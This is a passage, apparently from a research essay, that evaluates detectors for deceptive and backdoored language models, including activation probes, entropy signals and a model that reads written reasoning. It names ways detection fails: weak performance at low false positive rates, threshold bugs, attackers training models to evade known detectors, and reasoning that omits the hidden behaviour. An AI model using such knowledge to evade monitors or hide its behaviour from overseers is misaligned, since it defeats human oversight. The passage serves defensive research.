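Probes, like entropy detectors, can have high AUROCs but perform poorly at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases with the threshold set for 2 per cent false positives, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. Thresholds are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of prompted lies at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues later found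 a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2 per cent.

Only one of the detectors that did best on the 13 trained models needed neither activations nor output probabilities. It used a second language model to read each model's written reasoning, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It did this well partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning mentioned the hidden behaviour. A model whose reasoning left it out would be much harder to catch this way.

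### Attackers who know the detector, and combined signals

A developer who plants a backdoor and knows how a detector works can train the model to evade it, so published detection rates mostly show how well detectors work against attackers who did not try to evade detection. This applies to activation probes as much as to entropy. Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors, and they call doing so an important next step.

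Defenders of entropy as a signal can reply that no single signal has to be reliable. Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, but consider detectors that support confident claims about what a model believes well out of reach. Microsoft's scanner already uses entropy alongside other signals, as one of three terms in its loss, so an attacker would have to defeat the other two as well.

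How much entropy adds to detection depends on how a defender combines it with other signals. If two detectors each have a false positive rate of 5 per cent and their errors are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm lowers the rate to 0.25 per cent. But if the entropy detector catches only 10 per cent of inputs that trigger an open-ended behaviour, the pair can catch at most 10 per cent. Accepting an alarm from either detector avoids this limit but raises the combined false positive rate to nearly 10 per cent. A defender may therefore have good reason to add a second check when entropy stays unusually low, but not to skip one because entropy is normal.
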